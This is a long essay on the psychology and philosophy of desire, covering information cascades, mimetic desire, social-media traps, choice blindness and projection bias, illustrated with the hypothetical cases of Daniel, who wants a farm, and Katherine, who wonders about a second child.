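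The same paper suggests that surgeons may have removed children's tonsils for this sort of reason. They operated on millions of children, usually unnecessarily, without controlled studies to support the practice. In England in 1938, the operation was half as common as the national average in some regions and three times as common in others. Only local medical opinion could explain the difference.

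The model assumes that an option is equally good or bad for everyone, so it fits decisions about tonsils better than decisions about farms. Bikhchandani and colleagues expect cascades to start later, and less often, where people's tastes differ. They add that some people may follow others into something that doesn't suit them. Priya would have seen anyone who decided against the farm, but Daniel is less likely to see such people, because those who view a smallholding and decide against it rarely make videos about it.

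In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a music website to test how popularity affects real choices. Their 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others belonged to one of eight separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song began with no downloads in each world, so the researchers could watch the same market develop eight times.

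In all eight worlds, downloads were spread more unequally across songs than in the independent group, whose members chose without seeing the counts. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were larger in a second experiment, which listed songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid. The songs that independent listeners liked best rarely did badly, and those they liked least rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

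In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts reversed the songs' displayed popularity rankings in a market with 12,207 participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

Downloading a song doesn't show a lasting want, though. The counts may have changed which songs people tried more than how much they liked them. Similarly, a video service that puts popular videos at the top could explain why Daniel came across goats rather than beehives, but not why he kept watching for eight months.

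### Imitating people one admires

René Girard, a French theorist who taught at Stanford, thought that imitation went deeper than this. Imitatio's *René Girard and Mimetic Theory* quotes his description of man as "the creature who does not know what to desire". People feel hunger without being taught, but Girard thought they learn what to want beyond such needs by copying a model. He called this mimetic desire. They want the object because they want to be like the model. If this is true of Daniel, he mainly wants to be the calm man in the video, and the goats are a way to become him.

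Girard thought it mattered how close the model is to the imitator. New World Encyclopedia's *René Girard* gives the example of Don Quixote, who copies a knight from a storybook and can never compete with him. A model on the imitator's own level can become a rival, and the rivalry makes the object seem more valuable. So Daniel might want the smallholding more if a colleague also bid for it, and lose interest if the colleague withdrew.

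Imitation may even affect what people remember wanting. Wisdom Portal describes how Marcel, in Proust's novel, goes to see a famous actress and is disappointed. After a diplomat and a newspaper reviewer praise her, he comes to believe that the performance had thrilled him. This is fiction, but it suggests caution if Daniel says he has always loved the countryside.

Experiments support part of Girard's theory, the claim that people tend to copy what others want. According to *Modulating Mimetic Preference with Theta Burst Stimulation of the Inferior Parietal Cortex*, decades of research have shown that people commonly prefer objects that others are trying to get, whatever the objects are worth. Children in a playground, for instance, run after the same toy when similar ones are lying about. The claim that people copy nearly everything they want goes much further, and a preference between toys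 is weak evidence about how people choose careers.

Luke Burgis, an entrepreneur who has popularised Girard, divides desires into "thick" and "thin". In Big Think's *How to know what you really want*, he compares thick desires to layers of rock built up over a person's life, and thin ones to leaves lying on top. Thin desires are highly imitative, and they fade when a new model comes along. Burgis thinks many people build careers on thin desires, and change career four or five times before they notice.

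His own experience was similar. He was about to sell his company to Zappos, whose chief executive he admired, when the deal collapsed and he felt relieved. He concluded that he had been copying a certain kind of startup founder.

Burgis uses "thin" to cover both being imitated and being short-lived. If a desire has to be both to count as thin, calling it thin doesn't show that imitated desires are short-lived. Burgis also says that parents and other childhood models shape people's thick desires, so imitation alone doesn't make a desire thin. In the Washington Examiner's *The businessman’s guide to transcending desire* (2021), Geoff Shullenberger objects that contrasting thick and thin desires risks bringing back what Girard called the "Romantic Lie", the myth that people's desires come from within themselves. He notes that Burgis calls thick desires only "less mimetic". Burgis may still be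 right that some wants are more deeply rooted in a person's life than others. But a helper would have to look at Daniel's life to tell whether this want is one of them, because knowing that he copied someone isn't enough.

### The fear of being left out

Some people want a thing mainly because they dislike being without it when everyone else has it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this with more than 1,000 US college students. They first asked students how much money each would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They then asked the same question, assuming the other participants had also been offered money to deactivate. Finally, they asked what students would pay, or need to be paid, to have all participants at their university deactivate, themselves included. Their answers could lead to real offers, so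 students had a reason to answer truthfully.

| Who leaves for four weeks | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | would need $55 | would need $47 |
| The student, when others have had offers to leave too | would need $39 | would need $37 |
| All participating students, including this one | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

Sixty per cent of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid something for everyone to leave. To see how a person can use a platform and still want it gone, write u(x, X) for what the student gets out of the situation. Here x is 1 if she uses the platform and 0 if she doesn't, and X is the share of other people who use it. Let u(0, 0) = 0 stand for a world without the platform. She is in what Bursztyn and colleagues call a product market trap if

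u(0, X) < u(1, X) < 0

so that using the platform is worse than a world without it, but staying off while others use it is worse still. For the average TikTok user, u(1, X) is about −$24. Since she would need $55 to leave alone, u(0, X) is about −$79.

The students placed a clearly positive value on the existence of map apps, so they weren't just expressing a dislike of technology. In a later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report that among users who stayed on a platform they wished didn't exist, 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram gave the fear of missing out as their main reason.

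The size of the trap is uncertain. Only about half of the students who began the surveys chose to take part in the deactivation study, and they may have felt differently about the platforms from those who didn't. When simply asked, 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, while 60% would have paid for a month without it on campus. Perhaps a month off appeals to people who wouldn't want to lose it for good. Still, the difference between needing $55 and paying $24 is hard to explain if students cared only about their own use.

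A student in this position really does want to be on TikTok. The want might last for years, but it could end within days if her friends left. She can truthfully answer yes if a helper asks whether she wants the app, and no if the helper asks whether she wants it to exist. Daniel's colleagues aren't buying goats, so he probably isn't in this kind of trap, unless most of his friends are now people he met in the videos' comments.

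### Pretending to want what others want

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. The student on TikTok does want to use the app, given that her friends do, but someone who falsifies a preference may want only to be seen wanting the thing. People can falsify a preference by lying outright or through misleading actions. Daniel, for example, could buy expensive boots and leave them where his friends will see them.

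Suppose ten friends have talked for a year about buying a farm together, but all of them have privately stopped wanting to. Sam is willing to say so first. Another friend will admit it after hearing one person do so, another after hearing two, and so on up to the last, who needs to hear nine. Once Sam speaks, the plan can collapse in an evening. But if the friend who needed to hear one person had needed to hear two, only Sam would speak up, and the other nine would go on planning the farm, even though everyone's private wants would be the same as before.

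Kuran used this kind of reasoning to explain why revolutions surprise people. In the summary by Bikhchandani and colleagues, people become more willing to voice opposition once they believe that the government will fall. A collapse like this can happen without anyone's want fading that day, even though it can look like the end of a fad. The friends had lost interest in the farm months before. A helper can check for this by speaking to each of them alone. Daniel's late nights with the videos are some evidence against it in his case, since he has no audience for them.

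### Names that rise fast and fall fast

First names are useful for studying how tastes fade, because new technology and advertising have little influence on which ones parents choose. Jonah Berger and Gaël Le Mens tracked names in France and the United States over a hundred years, and counted a name as abandoned once it fell below a tenth of its peak. According to Knowledge at Wharton, they found that names that rose faster also fell faster. A name that reached a given level of popularity 10% faster later declined at a 12.5% higher rate. Charlene, Kristi and Tricia each peaked at about 0.2% of American girls born in a year. Charlene rose slowly from 1910 to about 1950 and declined slowly, while Tricia rose sharply around 1970 and by 1980 was less common than the other two. Names that rose quickly also went to fewer children overall.

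Berger and Le Mens then asked 661 expectant parents in the United States how likely they were to choose each of 30 names. The parents saw no popularity figures, but they were less keen on names that had recently risen sharply. They seem to have worried that such a name would be a short-lived fad. Berger thinks this matters for products that tell others something about their owner, such as clothes, and much less for a disk drive. *Preventing Cultural Tastes from Losing Popularity* (Rackowitz, Veseli and Clement, 2023) found the same pattern in clothing brands.

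Researchers disagree about what causes this pattern. Bentley and Ormerod (2009), in *Traditional models already explain adoption/abandonment pattern*, argue that ordinary models of how things spread account for it without special assumptions about psychology. Such models usually assume a fixed pool of possible adopters that gradually runs out. Berger and Le Mens (2009), in *Reply to Bentley and Ormerod*, rejected this explanation, which does seem to fit names poorly, since there are new parents every year. Kessler, Maruvka and colleagues (2012), in *You Name It*, get a similar pattern from a model in which names spread like an infection, with delay and memory.

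A study by Todd Gureckis and Robert Goldstone seems to point the other way. It found that American parents were drawn to names that had recently become more popular, Medical Xpress (2009) reports. Perhaps a steady rise attracts parents but a very steep one puts them off. However, *The Effect of Selection Bias in Studies of Fads and Fashions* (Denrell and Kovács, 2015) shows that researchers who study only things that were once popular can find this kind of momentum where there is none.

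To avoid this mistake, Denrell and Kovács followed 662,868 words that first appeared in the *New York Times* after 1989. Only about 3% reached ten mentions in a year, and two-thirds of those later dropped to zero. So fading is common even among things that catch on, though some last. A friend who judges Daniel's plan by famous crazes is working from a biased sample, because it leaves out words like "iPod" and "eBay" that caught on and stayed in use.

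The studies of names and words also don't measure what Daniel's friend wants to know, because a fad can end while many of the people who took it up still want the same thing. When a name goes out of fashion, new parents stop choosing it, but the parents who already have a Tricia don't rename her, and they may like the name as much as ever.

### What the source of a want can tell us

Suppose the friend says to Daniel, "You got this from the internet, so it isn't really you, and you'll be over it by Christmas." The friend is probably right about where the want came from, but neither conclusion follows.

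A want that came from other people can still be Daniel's own, like the love of Handel that began with a borrowed CD, and it can last. A woman might start running because everyone in her office runs, find that she likes it, and still be running thirty years after her colleagues have given up. Another person might take up Finnish grammar without anyone's influence and tire of it within days. If Daniel gave up the farm just because thousands of others want one, he would still be letting the crowd decide. Shullenberger makes the same point about contrarians, who are still influenced by the crowd when they do the opposite of what it does.

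Knowing where a want came from is more useful for predicting whether it will last when it shows what still sustains the want. If Daniel wants to farm only because so many others seem happy doing it, and he has never tried it himself, a few bad reports could change his mind. If he is copying one man, he may lose interest when that man sells his goats or when he finds someone new to admire. If he mostly enjoys being known as the one who is leaving, he may lose interest once three of his colleagues are leaving too. How fast the idea has spread is also some evidence, especially if farming has become a way to tell people who you are, but it is weaker because it mainly predicts how many new people will take up the idea.

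Daniel's experience since he picked up the idea also matters. If he had worked on a farm for a winter and still wanted one, it would hardly matter that he got the idea from a video. So far he has only watched videos. His friend could ask whether he would still want the farm if his favourite channel closed and he could never tell anyone he had moved. Daniel can only guess, but if one of the people he watches gives up and goes back to the city, his friend can see whether Daniel starts looking at smallholdings less often.

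## How people find out what they want, and how they get it wrong

If Daniel's friend asks whether he would still want the farm with nobody watching, Daniel will probably answer within a few seconds, though it is less obvious how he would arrive at the answer. Philosophers have described at least four ways he could do it: he could settle whether a farm is worth wanting, consider how desirable the life would be, work out what is causing his daydreams, or interpret himself much as he would somebody else.

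Lawlor's Katherine, the young mother who wonders whether she wants another child, is a good test case for these. The question matters a great deal to her, and after months of thinking about it on and off, she still can't answer it.

### Deciding whether it is worth wanting

Richard Moran starts with belief. If someone asks whether you believe it will rain, you normally think about the clouds, not your own mind. Once you have made up your mind about the rain, you also know what you believe. Moran thinks fears and desires work similarly. In Lawlor's summary, a person who wonders whether they fear unemployment asks instead whether unemployment is something to fear. By concluding that it is, they come to have the fear and to know that they have it.

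Katherine would follow the procedure like this:

1. She replaces the question "Do I want another child?" with "Is another child to be wanted?"
2. She weighs the reasons, such as company for her son, the cost and the broken sleep.
3. She makes up her mind.
4. In doing so she forms the desire, or forms it afresh, and so she knows she has it.

On Moran's account, a person knows what she wants in roughly the way she knows what she has decided. He doesn't claim that people form all their desires by deliberating, and he accepts that they can learn about a desire in other ways. For example, a therapist might convince a patient that he wants revenge. But if the patient sees no reason for revenge, the desire will seem foreign to him, and Moran doesn't count this as ordinary self-knowledge. He also describes a woman who learns from someone else that she feels betrayed. If her own verdict on the feeling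 makes no difference to it, he writes, the information "may as well be about some other person".

In The Philosophers' Magazine, Cassam objects that we want many things regardless of our reasons. Suppose the diner's doctor has told him to cut down on drink, so he has a good reason not to want a gin and tonic, but he wants one anyway. If he tried to find out what he wants by asking what he ought to want, he would get the wrong answer. Cassam thinks the method would suit only an imaginary creature, *homo philosophicus*, whose reasons determine all its desires.

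The problem also arises in cases that don't involve drink. Webber (2016), in *Knowing One's Own Desires*, gives the example of someone who concludes that it would be good to cycle to work but still wants to drive. Moran himself conceded in 2004 that an activity can appeal to him precisely because it is disgusting, and that he would still acknowledge the desire as his own. This is hard to reconcile with the procedure, because he is attracted by the very feature he judges to be bad.

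Moran could say that the question is whether the thing is attractive, not whether it is good, and one of his examples suggests this. He says that wanting to change jobs depends on beliefs about oneself, one's present job and one's prospects elsewhere, and that the desire should normally go if new beliefs leave it without support. Likewise, we would expect Daniel to want a farm less if he learned that smallholders spend half the week on paperwork. But Webber points out that to judge how attractive a job is, a person has to know how much they want its various features. So Daniel can use the procedure to find out whether he wants a farm only if he already knows, in some other way, how he feels about paperwork. Webber finds such a way in Jean-Paul Sartre, who thought that desires affect how the world appears to people, and that people can notice a desire by attending to how things seem to them.

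Lawlor objects that Moran has answered a different question. Katherine could decide that a second child would be good for her family and still ask whether she wants one, or whether she is only responding to what her relatives expect. She could also discover that she wants one and decide not to have one. The objection seems right. Moran's procedure probably works best when a person has no settled desire to discover, as when a friend suggests a film the person has never heard of.

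### Considering the option itself

Byrne, in *Knowing What I Want*, also thinks people learn what they want by looking outwards, but he asks less of them than Moran does. Suppose a companion offers you a choice for dinner between a sushi bar on the far side of town and an Indian restaurant just over the road, and asks which you want. You think about the food, the décor and the taxi ride, and hardly at all about your own mind. Byrne's first attempt at a rule for this is:

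If doing X is the best option, believe that you want to do X.

The rule fails in two ways. You might be delighted to eat at either place, in which case you want sushi too, even though the Indian restaurant is slightly better. Or you might dislike both cuisines and the companion as well, and go only because he would refuse to publish your poetry if you cancelled. Then the Indian restaurant is the best option and you don't want to go. Byrne therefore replaces "best" with "desirable", in the dictionary sense of pleasant, delectable or excellent:

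If doing X is a desirable option, believe that you want to do X.

This rule would be an unreliable way to find out what other people want. Walking to work tomorrow may be desirable for Byrne's character Pam, because it would spare her hours in a traffic jam, but she doesn't know about the jam and wants to drive. The rule works in one's own case because people mostly want what they consider desirable.

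Byrne gives an exception, in which he lies miserable on the sofa, knowing that a bike ride by the river would be lovely but not wanting to go. He thinks that people in this state don't apply the rule, because they know that they intend to stay on the sofa and that there is nothing good about staying. If they wanted to ride, they would wonder why they hadn't got up. This seems true to life, but it means that they reason partly from what they intend to do, and not only from the merits of the ride.

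*Introspection, transparency, and desire* (Roche, 2023) defends Byrne's method by discussing the case of Sinclair, who has decided that he urgently needs to quit smoking. Sinclair judges that a cigarette would be undesirable, all things considered. Yet he keeps checking his watch before his break, glances at a colleague's purse with cigarettes in it, and pictures himself smoking. Roche suggests that Sinclair may have an urge for nicotine but no desire for a cigarette. For readers who find this too convenient, Roche adds that people have several ways of learning what they want. Sinclair may skip Byrne's method because he has so much evidence of his craving, or use the method and then overrule the result.

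The second reply is better, but it concedes a lot. It implies that people have to rely on other evidence when a desire and a judgment conflict, which is often when they most need help. Lawlor raises a related difficulty. If someone could offer Katherine another child, she wouldn't know at once whether to say yes. She would have to notice how she responds to the thought.

Another worry is that "desirable" might just mean "desired", so a person would need to know what they want before they could use the rule. Byrne replies that people deciding whether to join a discussion consider whether they will impress everyone or embarrass themselves, not whether they want to join. But Marcus, in *Knowing what you Want*, doubts that the things people consider are always facts about the outside world. When a person asks whether ice cream tastes good, they mean whether it tastes good to them.

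### Tracing images and feelings to their cause

In Lawlor's own account, finding out what one wants is detective work. It begins with Katherine standing by her sleeping son's crib, startled to hear the words "have another" in her head. She can't tell whether they are an order, a question, or the answer to something she has been considering without realizing it. The words don't feel decisive, so she takes them as a question and starts paying attention.

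Katherine's first evidence of what she wants comes unprompted. While putting away clothes that no longer fit her son, she remembers holding a newborn. She also seems to envy a pregnant acquaintance. These feelings would be enough for some people, but Katherine has felt wistful about her son's growing up for months, so for her they are routine and don't settle anything.

Katherine then tries out an answer by saying to herself, "I think I want another," and waiting to see whether she resists it. She may find herself thinking, "No, that's not it." She could give up here, but Lawlor thinks that "I just don't know" is rarely a stable place to stop. If Katherine never has another child, she will feel some pressure to explain it, perhaps by saying that she wanted one but not enough. If she says that she both wants and doesn't want a child, other people will ask which she wants more, and so will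 she.

If she keeps going, she searches more actively, asking herself why she keeps thinking about this, replaying the daydreams and trying to fill them out. She may now notice that the imagined child is always just like her son, and find herself fantasizing about freezing him in time. "What I really want is to have him all over again" would explain these fantasies better than her first answer did. It would also matter a great deal in practice, because a second child could not give her that. Lawlor leaves open whether the search ends there. Katherine might instead find that she enjoys imagining even the crying and the night feeds, which would be harder to explain as nostalgia for her son.

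Throughout, Katherine asks what is *causing* her thoughts, and not what would justify them. She can therefore uncover a desire that she considers unreasonable, which Moran's procedure would tend to miss. According to Lawlor, a correct answer has two characteristic marks:

- The desire explains why these particular images occupy so much of her mental life.
- Accepting the answer changes what she imagines next. She feels hope or anticipation where she felt none before, and instead of asking "Do I want this?" she asks "How might we?"

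Neither mark is proof. Lawlor warns that being able to live with an answer doesn't show that it is right. Some people find not knowing so uncomfortable that they cling to the first answer they think of and try to live by it. Others live with an answer for a while to test it, as Katherine might by keeping the old baby clothes just in case. Either way, the answer could feel comfortable for months and still be wrong.

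The second mark seems weaker for the same reason. Anyone who firmly believed they wanted something would look forward to it and make plans. Daniel has begun to ask how he could afford a smallholding, but he would do that whether he had found out what he wants or had merely settled on an answer. The first mark is more useful, because if his daydreams contain no animals or mud, a desire to farm is a poor explanation of them.

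People sometimes find out more quickly, when bad news about something reveals that they wanted it. Cassam takes an example from Proust, whose narrator believes he no longer loves Albertine until he hears that she has gone and his anguish shows him he was wrong. If a smallholding that Daniel has been watching sells to someone else, he could notice whether he feels disappointed or relieved.

Marcus objects that a person who infers a desire in this way knows it as an outsider would. He imagines Issa, who is hungry but doesn't know what she wants to eat. Her roommate Rudy says "ice cream", because he has noticed that she is always happy when she chooses it and always regrets choosing anything else. Issa believes him and goes to the freezer. In Marcus's view she is acting on Rudy's advice, because the thought of ice cream doesn't itself move her. On another night she wakes up craving ice cream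 and goes to the kitchen, and then she knows what she wants by wanting it.

Marcus has shown that learning about a desire is different from feeling it. This doesn't mean Rudy was wrong, and Marcus accepts that Lawlor's kind of self-observation can bring a person back to feeling what they want. He thinks that to want something, in the sense connected with pleasure, is to enjoy imagining it, and that a person knows what they want only if the thing gives them the pleasure they imagined. A man might pursue marriage to a film star and realize later that he had wanted the girl next door all along. By this standard, Katherine couldn't be sure she wanted a child until the baby arrived. It seems more helpful to say she could know she wants a child and still be wrong about what life with two children would be like.

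### Interpreting oneself as one interprets others

Carruthers goes further than Lawlor, who thinks inference is only one of several routes to self-knowledge. Carruthers thinks people learn about their own attitudes with the same ability they use to work out what other people think and want. As Roche mentions in a note, he makes an exception for sensory states, including mental images, which he thinks people are aware of without having to interpret them. So Katherine can be aware of the picture of a newborn and the sound of the words "have another", but she has to interpret them to find out about the desire.

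To use this method, Katherine would collect everything she knows about herself, including what she has done lately, and ask what someone like that probably wants. She has kept the baby clothes, she changes the subject when her husband mentions a bigger car, and she pictures a newborn most evenings. A friend could use the same method on her, but Katherine would have more evidence.

Even philosophers who think people have a special way of knowing their own minds often accept that people sometimes interpret themselves this way. Roche cites Alvin Goldman, who needed such interpretation to explain confabulation, in which people sincerely give a false account of themselves. Philosophers disagree about how much self-knowledge works this way. If nearly all of it does, misleading evidence should easily lead people to report wants they don't have, and observers with the same evidence should be about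 as good at identifying those people's wants as the people themselves.

### Inventing a reason

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None of them mentioned its position, and they explained their choice by citing differences that did not exist.

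These people clearly didn't know why they chose as they did, but it is much less clear that they were wrong about what they wanted. The stockings were identical, so they had no real preference to be wrong about, and once they had picked a pair, they may well have wanted it. Similarly, Katherine might say she wants another child because she loved growing up in a big family, when the real cause is that her best friend has just had one. She could still be right that she wants another child.

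More recent work suggests that people can explain their choices better than the stocking study implied. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies of choices between options that differ in several ways, such as homes or films. Participants made their choices, then reported how they thought they had decided. The researchers used computer models to work out from the choices how each person had actually decided, and compared this with the person's report. Accuracy varied a lot from person to person, but it was often high, and higher than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. Participants also described their own choices more accurately than informed observers did.

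The comparison with observers counts against the idea that people are only well-informed spectators of themselves. Carruthers could reply that the participants had access to images and inner speech, and the observers didn't. In either case, we learn more about desires from these results than from the stocking study, because someone who knows that they gave more weight to the garden than to the extra bedroom knows something about what they want in a home.

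### Defending a choice one didn't make

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues gave people false evidence about their own choices. They showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, then presented the chosen photograph again and asked for the reasons. On some trials they used sleight of hand to present the other face. People noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time, and many explained why they had preferred a face they had just turned down. This is usually called *choice blindness*. According to *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, the reasons people gave for the swapped faces did not differ significantly from their reasons for real choices in features such as certainty, emotionality and complexity.

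The figure of 13% depends on what one counts. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, repeated the experiment on a computer with 32 people in Singapore. Each person saw 20 pairs of faces, and the researchers swapped five of their choices. The same experiment gives four quite different results:

| What one counts | Share |
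|---|---|
| Swaps that people noticed at the time | 16.9% |
| People who noticed at least one swap at the time | 37.5% |
| People who had mentioned a swap by the time the researchers asked about problems with the task | 75% |
| People who said it had happened to them, after hearing that some participants saw swapped faces | 81.3% |

The last two figures may be too high, because some people could have been guessing or agreeing with a suggestion. But the first figure alone would be misleading, since most of these people seem to have realized at some point that something was wrong. Even so, seven of the 12 people who caught a swap at the time missed a later one, and only one person caught all five.

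Wu found that people noticed swaps even less often in a task with text. Fifty people chose the better of two answers written by an AI system, but on four trials each, the answers were swapped and they had to justify the one they had rejected. They noticed 9% of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 people noticed none. Some of the justifications fitted the answer the person had originally picked and not the one on the screen. These people may have remembered something about their choice without being able to say that the answer had changed.

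One objection to all these experiments is that people may not check. They have seen a face for a few seconds, they trust the experimenter, and the choice has no consequences. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2023) made it easier to complain by giving their 80 participants, who picked faces by moving a cursor, a button that read "I actually prefer the other face". When the researchers swapped the faces, participants still accepted the wrong one 77% of the time.

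In another condition, the researchers made the cursor veer towards the wrong side of the screen but then showed the face that the participant had wanted. Participants rejected it 59% of the time, saying with great confidence that they preferred the other face, apparently because their hand seemed to have gone to the wrong place. When the researchers did not interfere, participants pressed the button only 1.6% of the time.

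This is good evidence for part of Carruthers's view. At least for slight preferences, people sometimes work out what they prefer from what they seem to have done, without being able to tell that they are doing so. But they still have the original preference even after giving a false account of it. When Taya and colleagues had participants rate every face separately about six minutes later, participants on average still rated the face they had originally chosen above the other one, even after a swap.

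The preference was weaker, though. Taya and colleagues measured the gap between the chosen and rejected faces in standard deviations of each person's ratings. Among the 25 people who also took part in a follow-up, the gap was 0.68 after they had only made a choice, 0.91 after they had explained their real choice, and 0.38 after they had explained a swapped one. Their ratings had shifted towards whichever face they believed they had picked. About two weeks later the gaps were 0.54, 0.58 and 0.55, so the effect of the swaps had disappeared.

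Earlier studies by Johansson and Hall had found larger shifts, but Taya and colleagues point out that participants in those studies always rated the supposedly chosen face first, and might have given it the higher rating to save effort. The Singapore study removed this cue and still found a shift, but no significant increase in how often people came to rate the rejected face higher. Vogel and colleagues asked their participants to choose again from some of the same pairs. Those who had wrongly rejected their preferred face were 2.59 times less likely to choose it the second time. After an ordinary swap, the change was small and not statistically significant.

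### Liking something because one chose it

Psychologists have claimed since the 1950s that choosing something makes people like it more. In the usual experiment, people rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated equally, and then rate everything again. They tend to rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. One explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having rejected something attractive, which people relieve by deciding that it was less attractive than they had thought.

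In 2010, M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that the same result could appear if nobody's preferences had changed. Suppose Katherine rates a holiday by a lake and a holiday on the coast, and gives both 7 out of 10. Ratings are imprecise, and she really likes the lake at 6.6 and the coast at 7.4. When she has to choose, she will probably choose the coast. If she then rates both holidays again, her new ratings will on average be close to her real liking. The researcher subtracts the change in the rejected item from the change in the chosen one:

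(7.4 − 7) − (6.6 − 7) = 0.8

Her choice has revealed a difference that her first ratings missed, although it looks as if choosing the coast made her like it more and the lake less. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated the experiment 10,000 times with people whose preferences never changed, and still found the pattern that dissonance theory predicts.

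One way to deal with the problem is to add a group who rate everything twice *before* they choose. Choosing can't have caused any change between their two ratings, so researchers can subtract that change from the one in the ordinary experiment. In their first study of this kind, Chen and Risen found no change left after the subtraction. When they made the choice more meaningful, they found a marginal effect (p = 0.06).

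Another solution is to have people choose blind. Tali Sharot and colleagues told participants that two holiday destinations would flash on a screen too briefly to see, and asked them to choose one anyway. The screen actually showed strings of nonsense letters, so the choices could not reveal any existing preference. Participants later gave higher ratings to the places they believed they had chosen, but not to places that a computer had chosen for them.

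Nakamura and Kawabata (2013), in *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, found the same thing with faces. The 20 people in their first experiment came to like the faces they thought they had picked as the ones they preferred. Other groups, asked to pick the face they did *not* prefer or the rounder face, showed no such change. So selecting something seems to make people like it more only if they think they selected it because they liked it. The effect remained in a further experiment even after participants learned that their choices had been random.

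Choosing seems to change what people like, but not by much. Izuma and Murayama combined four studies that dealt with Chen and Risen's objection and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations. An earlier review, mostly of studies that had not dealt with it, found an average of 0.61. It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. Sharot and colleagues reported that it lasted about three years, but Izuma and Murayama doubt that the study had a suitable control group over that period.

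These results complicate Lawlor's advice to try a desire on. If Katherine spends a month acting as though she wants another child, she may come to want one slightly more, and then take this as evidence that she wanted one all along. Lawlor attributes to Charles Taylor the stronger view that people partly create their feelings by interpreting them. The experiments support a very modest version of that view, and only for things like faces and holidays.

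### Listing reasons first

Some people try to avoid these mistakes by thinking harder before they choose. In a 1993 study by Timothy Wilson and colleagues, students chose a poster to take home, and some first wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. These students were more likely than the others to choose a humorous poster instead of an art print, and about three weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice.

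This is likely because some reasons are easier to put into words than others. It is easier to say why a picture of a cat is funny than why a Monet is pleasant. A student who relies on the list therefore gives too much weight to the humor, which has worn off by the third week.

The study suggests that listing reasons is an unreliable way to discover a taste one already has. It doesn't show that the students were wrong about what they wanted when they chose, because listing reasons may have given them a new desire that soon faded. Moran, who thinks people can form a desire by deliberating, could accept that explanation. The study is also consistent with the work by Morris and colleagues, since a person may be able to report accurately how they chose and still choose worse when they have to justify each option in advance.

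Daniel's list would have the same weakness. "Fresh air" and "no boss" are easy to write down. The comfort of seeing the same four people every Thursday for football is harder to describe, so he might leave it out. He would still be foolish to take on a mortgage without writing anything down, because whether he can afford a farm doesn't depend on his tastes.

### Weak preferences and important ones

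There is some evidence that people know what they want better when it matters, but not enough to conclude that psychologists can fool them only about stockings and strangers' faces. Among people in the Singapore study who had already caught one swap, those who felt surer of a choice were more likely to catch a later swap. Vogel and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the strength of a preference affected detection. People notice changes to their moral attitudes more often than they notice swapped faces. Wu reports that, at the time, they noticed between 33% and 50% of the changes to their stated views.

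But they missed at least half, and some went on to defend the opposite of their own position on a contested issue. Making a choice more personal doesn't necessarily help. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, about one in ten of 87 adolescents noticed a swap at the time, and how relevant the choice was to them made little difference. More than half reported the swap afterwards.

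Another problem with the conclusion is that a preference about something important can still be weak or unsettled. Nobody could persuade a woman who has longed for a second child for five years that she said last week she didn't want one. Katherine's question is just as important, but she has no firm answer, so if her sister said, "You told me you were done with babies," she might start to explain why she was. For ethical reasons, no experiment has tested this on a decision of that size, so we can't say how likely it is.

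Daniel's friend should therefore be careful about telling him what he wants. "You've always hated the city" might be false, and Daniel might still agree and supply reasons. It would be safer for the friend to ask Daniel to describe the life he imagines, and write down his answer, before offering any interpretation. A month later, the friend could ask again without showing him the notes and see whether he describes the same life.

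## Predicting whether a want will last

Suppose that a month later Daniel describes the same farm, down to the colour of the gate. His friend would know that the want has been steady so far, but not whether Daniel will still have it in three years. How long a desire lasts depends on what keeps it going, and people can't feel that the way they feel the desire. A longing for a farm may feel the same whether a love of animals or a dreadful manager sustains it, but in the second case it will probably end when the manager retires.

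People both underestimate and overestimate how long a want will last. In one set of American figures, only 15% of high school students who smoked less than a cigarette a day thought they might still be smoking in five years, but 42% were. Members of three New England health clubs seem to have made the opposite mistake. Those on a flat monthly fee paid about $17 a visit, when they could have paid $10 each time. Presumably they had expected to want exercise more often than they did, though some may have wanted it and lacked the willpower.

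### Projecting today's tastes onto the future

Both examples come from Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*. Projection bias is their name for a tendency to exaggerate how closely one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones. They think people usually know which way their tastes will change but underestimate how far. In the simplest version of their model,

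predicted value = (1 − α) × true future value + α × present value

where α is a number from 0 to 1. Someone with an α of 0 predicts their future tastes correctly, and someone with an α of 1 assumes that they will never change.

On a Sunday night, let the farm be worth 8 to Daniel. Once he has lived there for a while, it will be worth only 2. If his α is 0.4, he predicts

(0.6 × 2) + (0.4 × 8) = 4.4

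Moving would mean giving up things worth 4 in the same units, including his salary and his football. Since 4.4 is more than 4, he moves, and ends up worse off by 2. He expects the farm to lose nearly half its appeal, but it loses three-quarters. A friend who warns him that the novelty will wear off is telling him something he already believes.

The clearest evidence for this pattern concerns snacks. Read and van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack that they would receive a week later, either late in the afternoon, when they could expect to be hungry, or straight after lunch. Some made the choice while hungry and others when they had just eaten. These are the shares who chose something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar:

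| | Will be hungry next week | Will have just eaten next week |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry now | 78% | 42% |
| Just eaten now | 56% | 26% |

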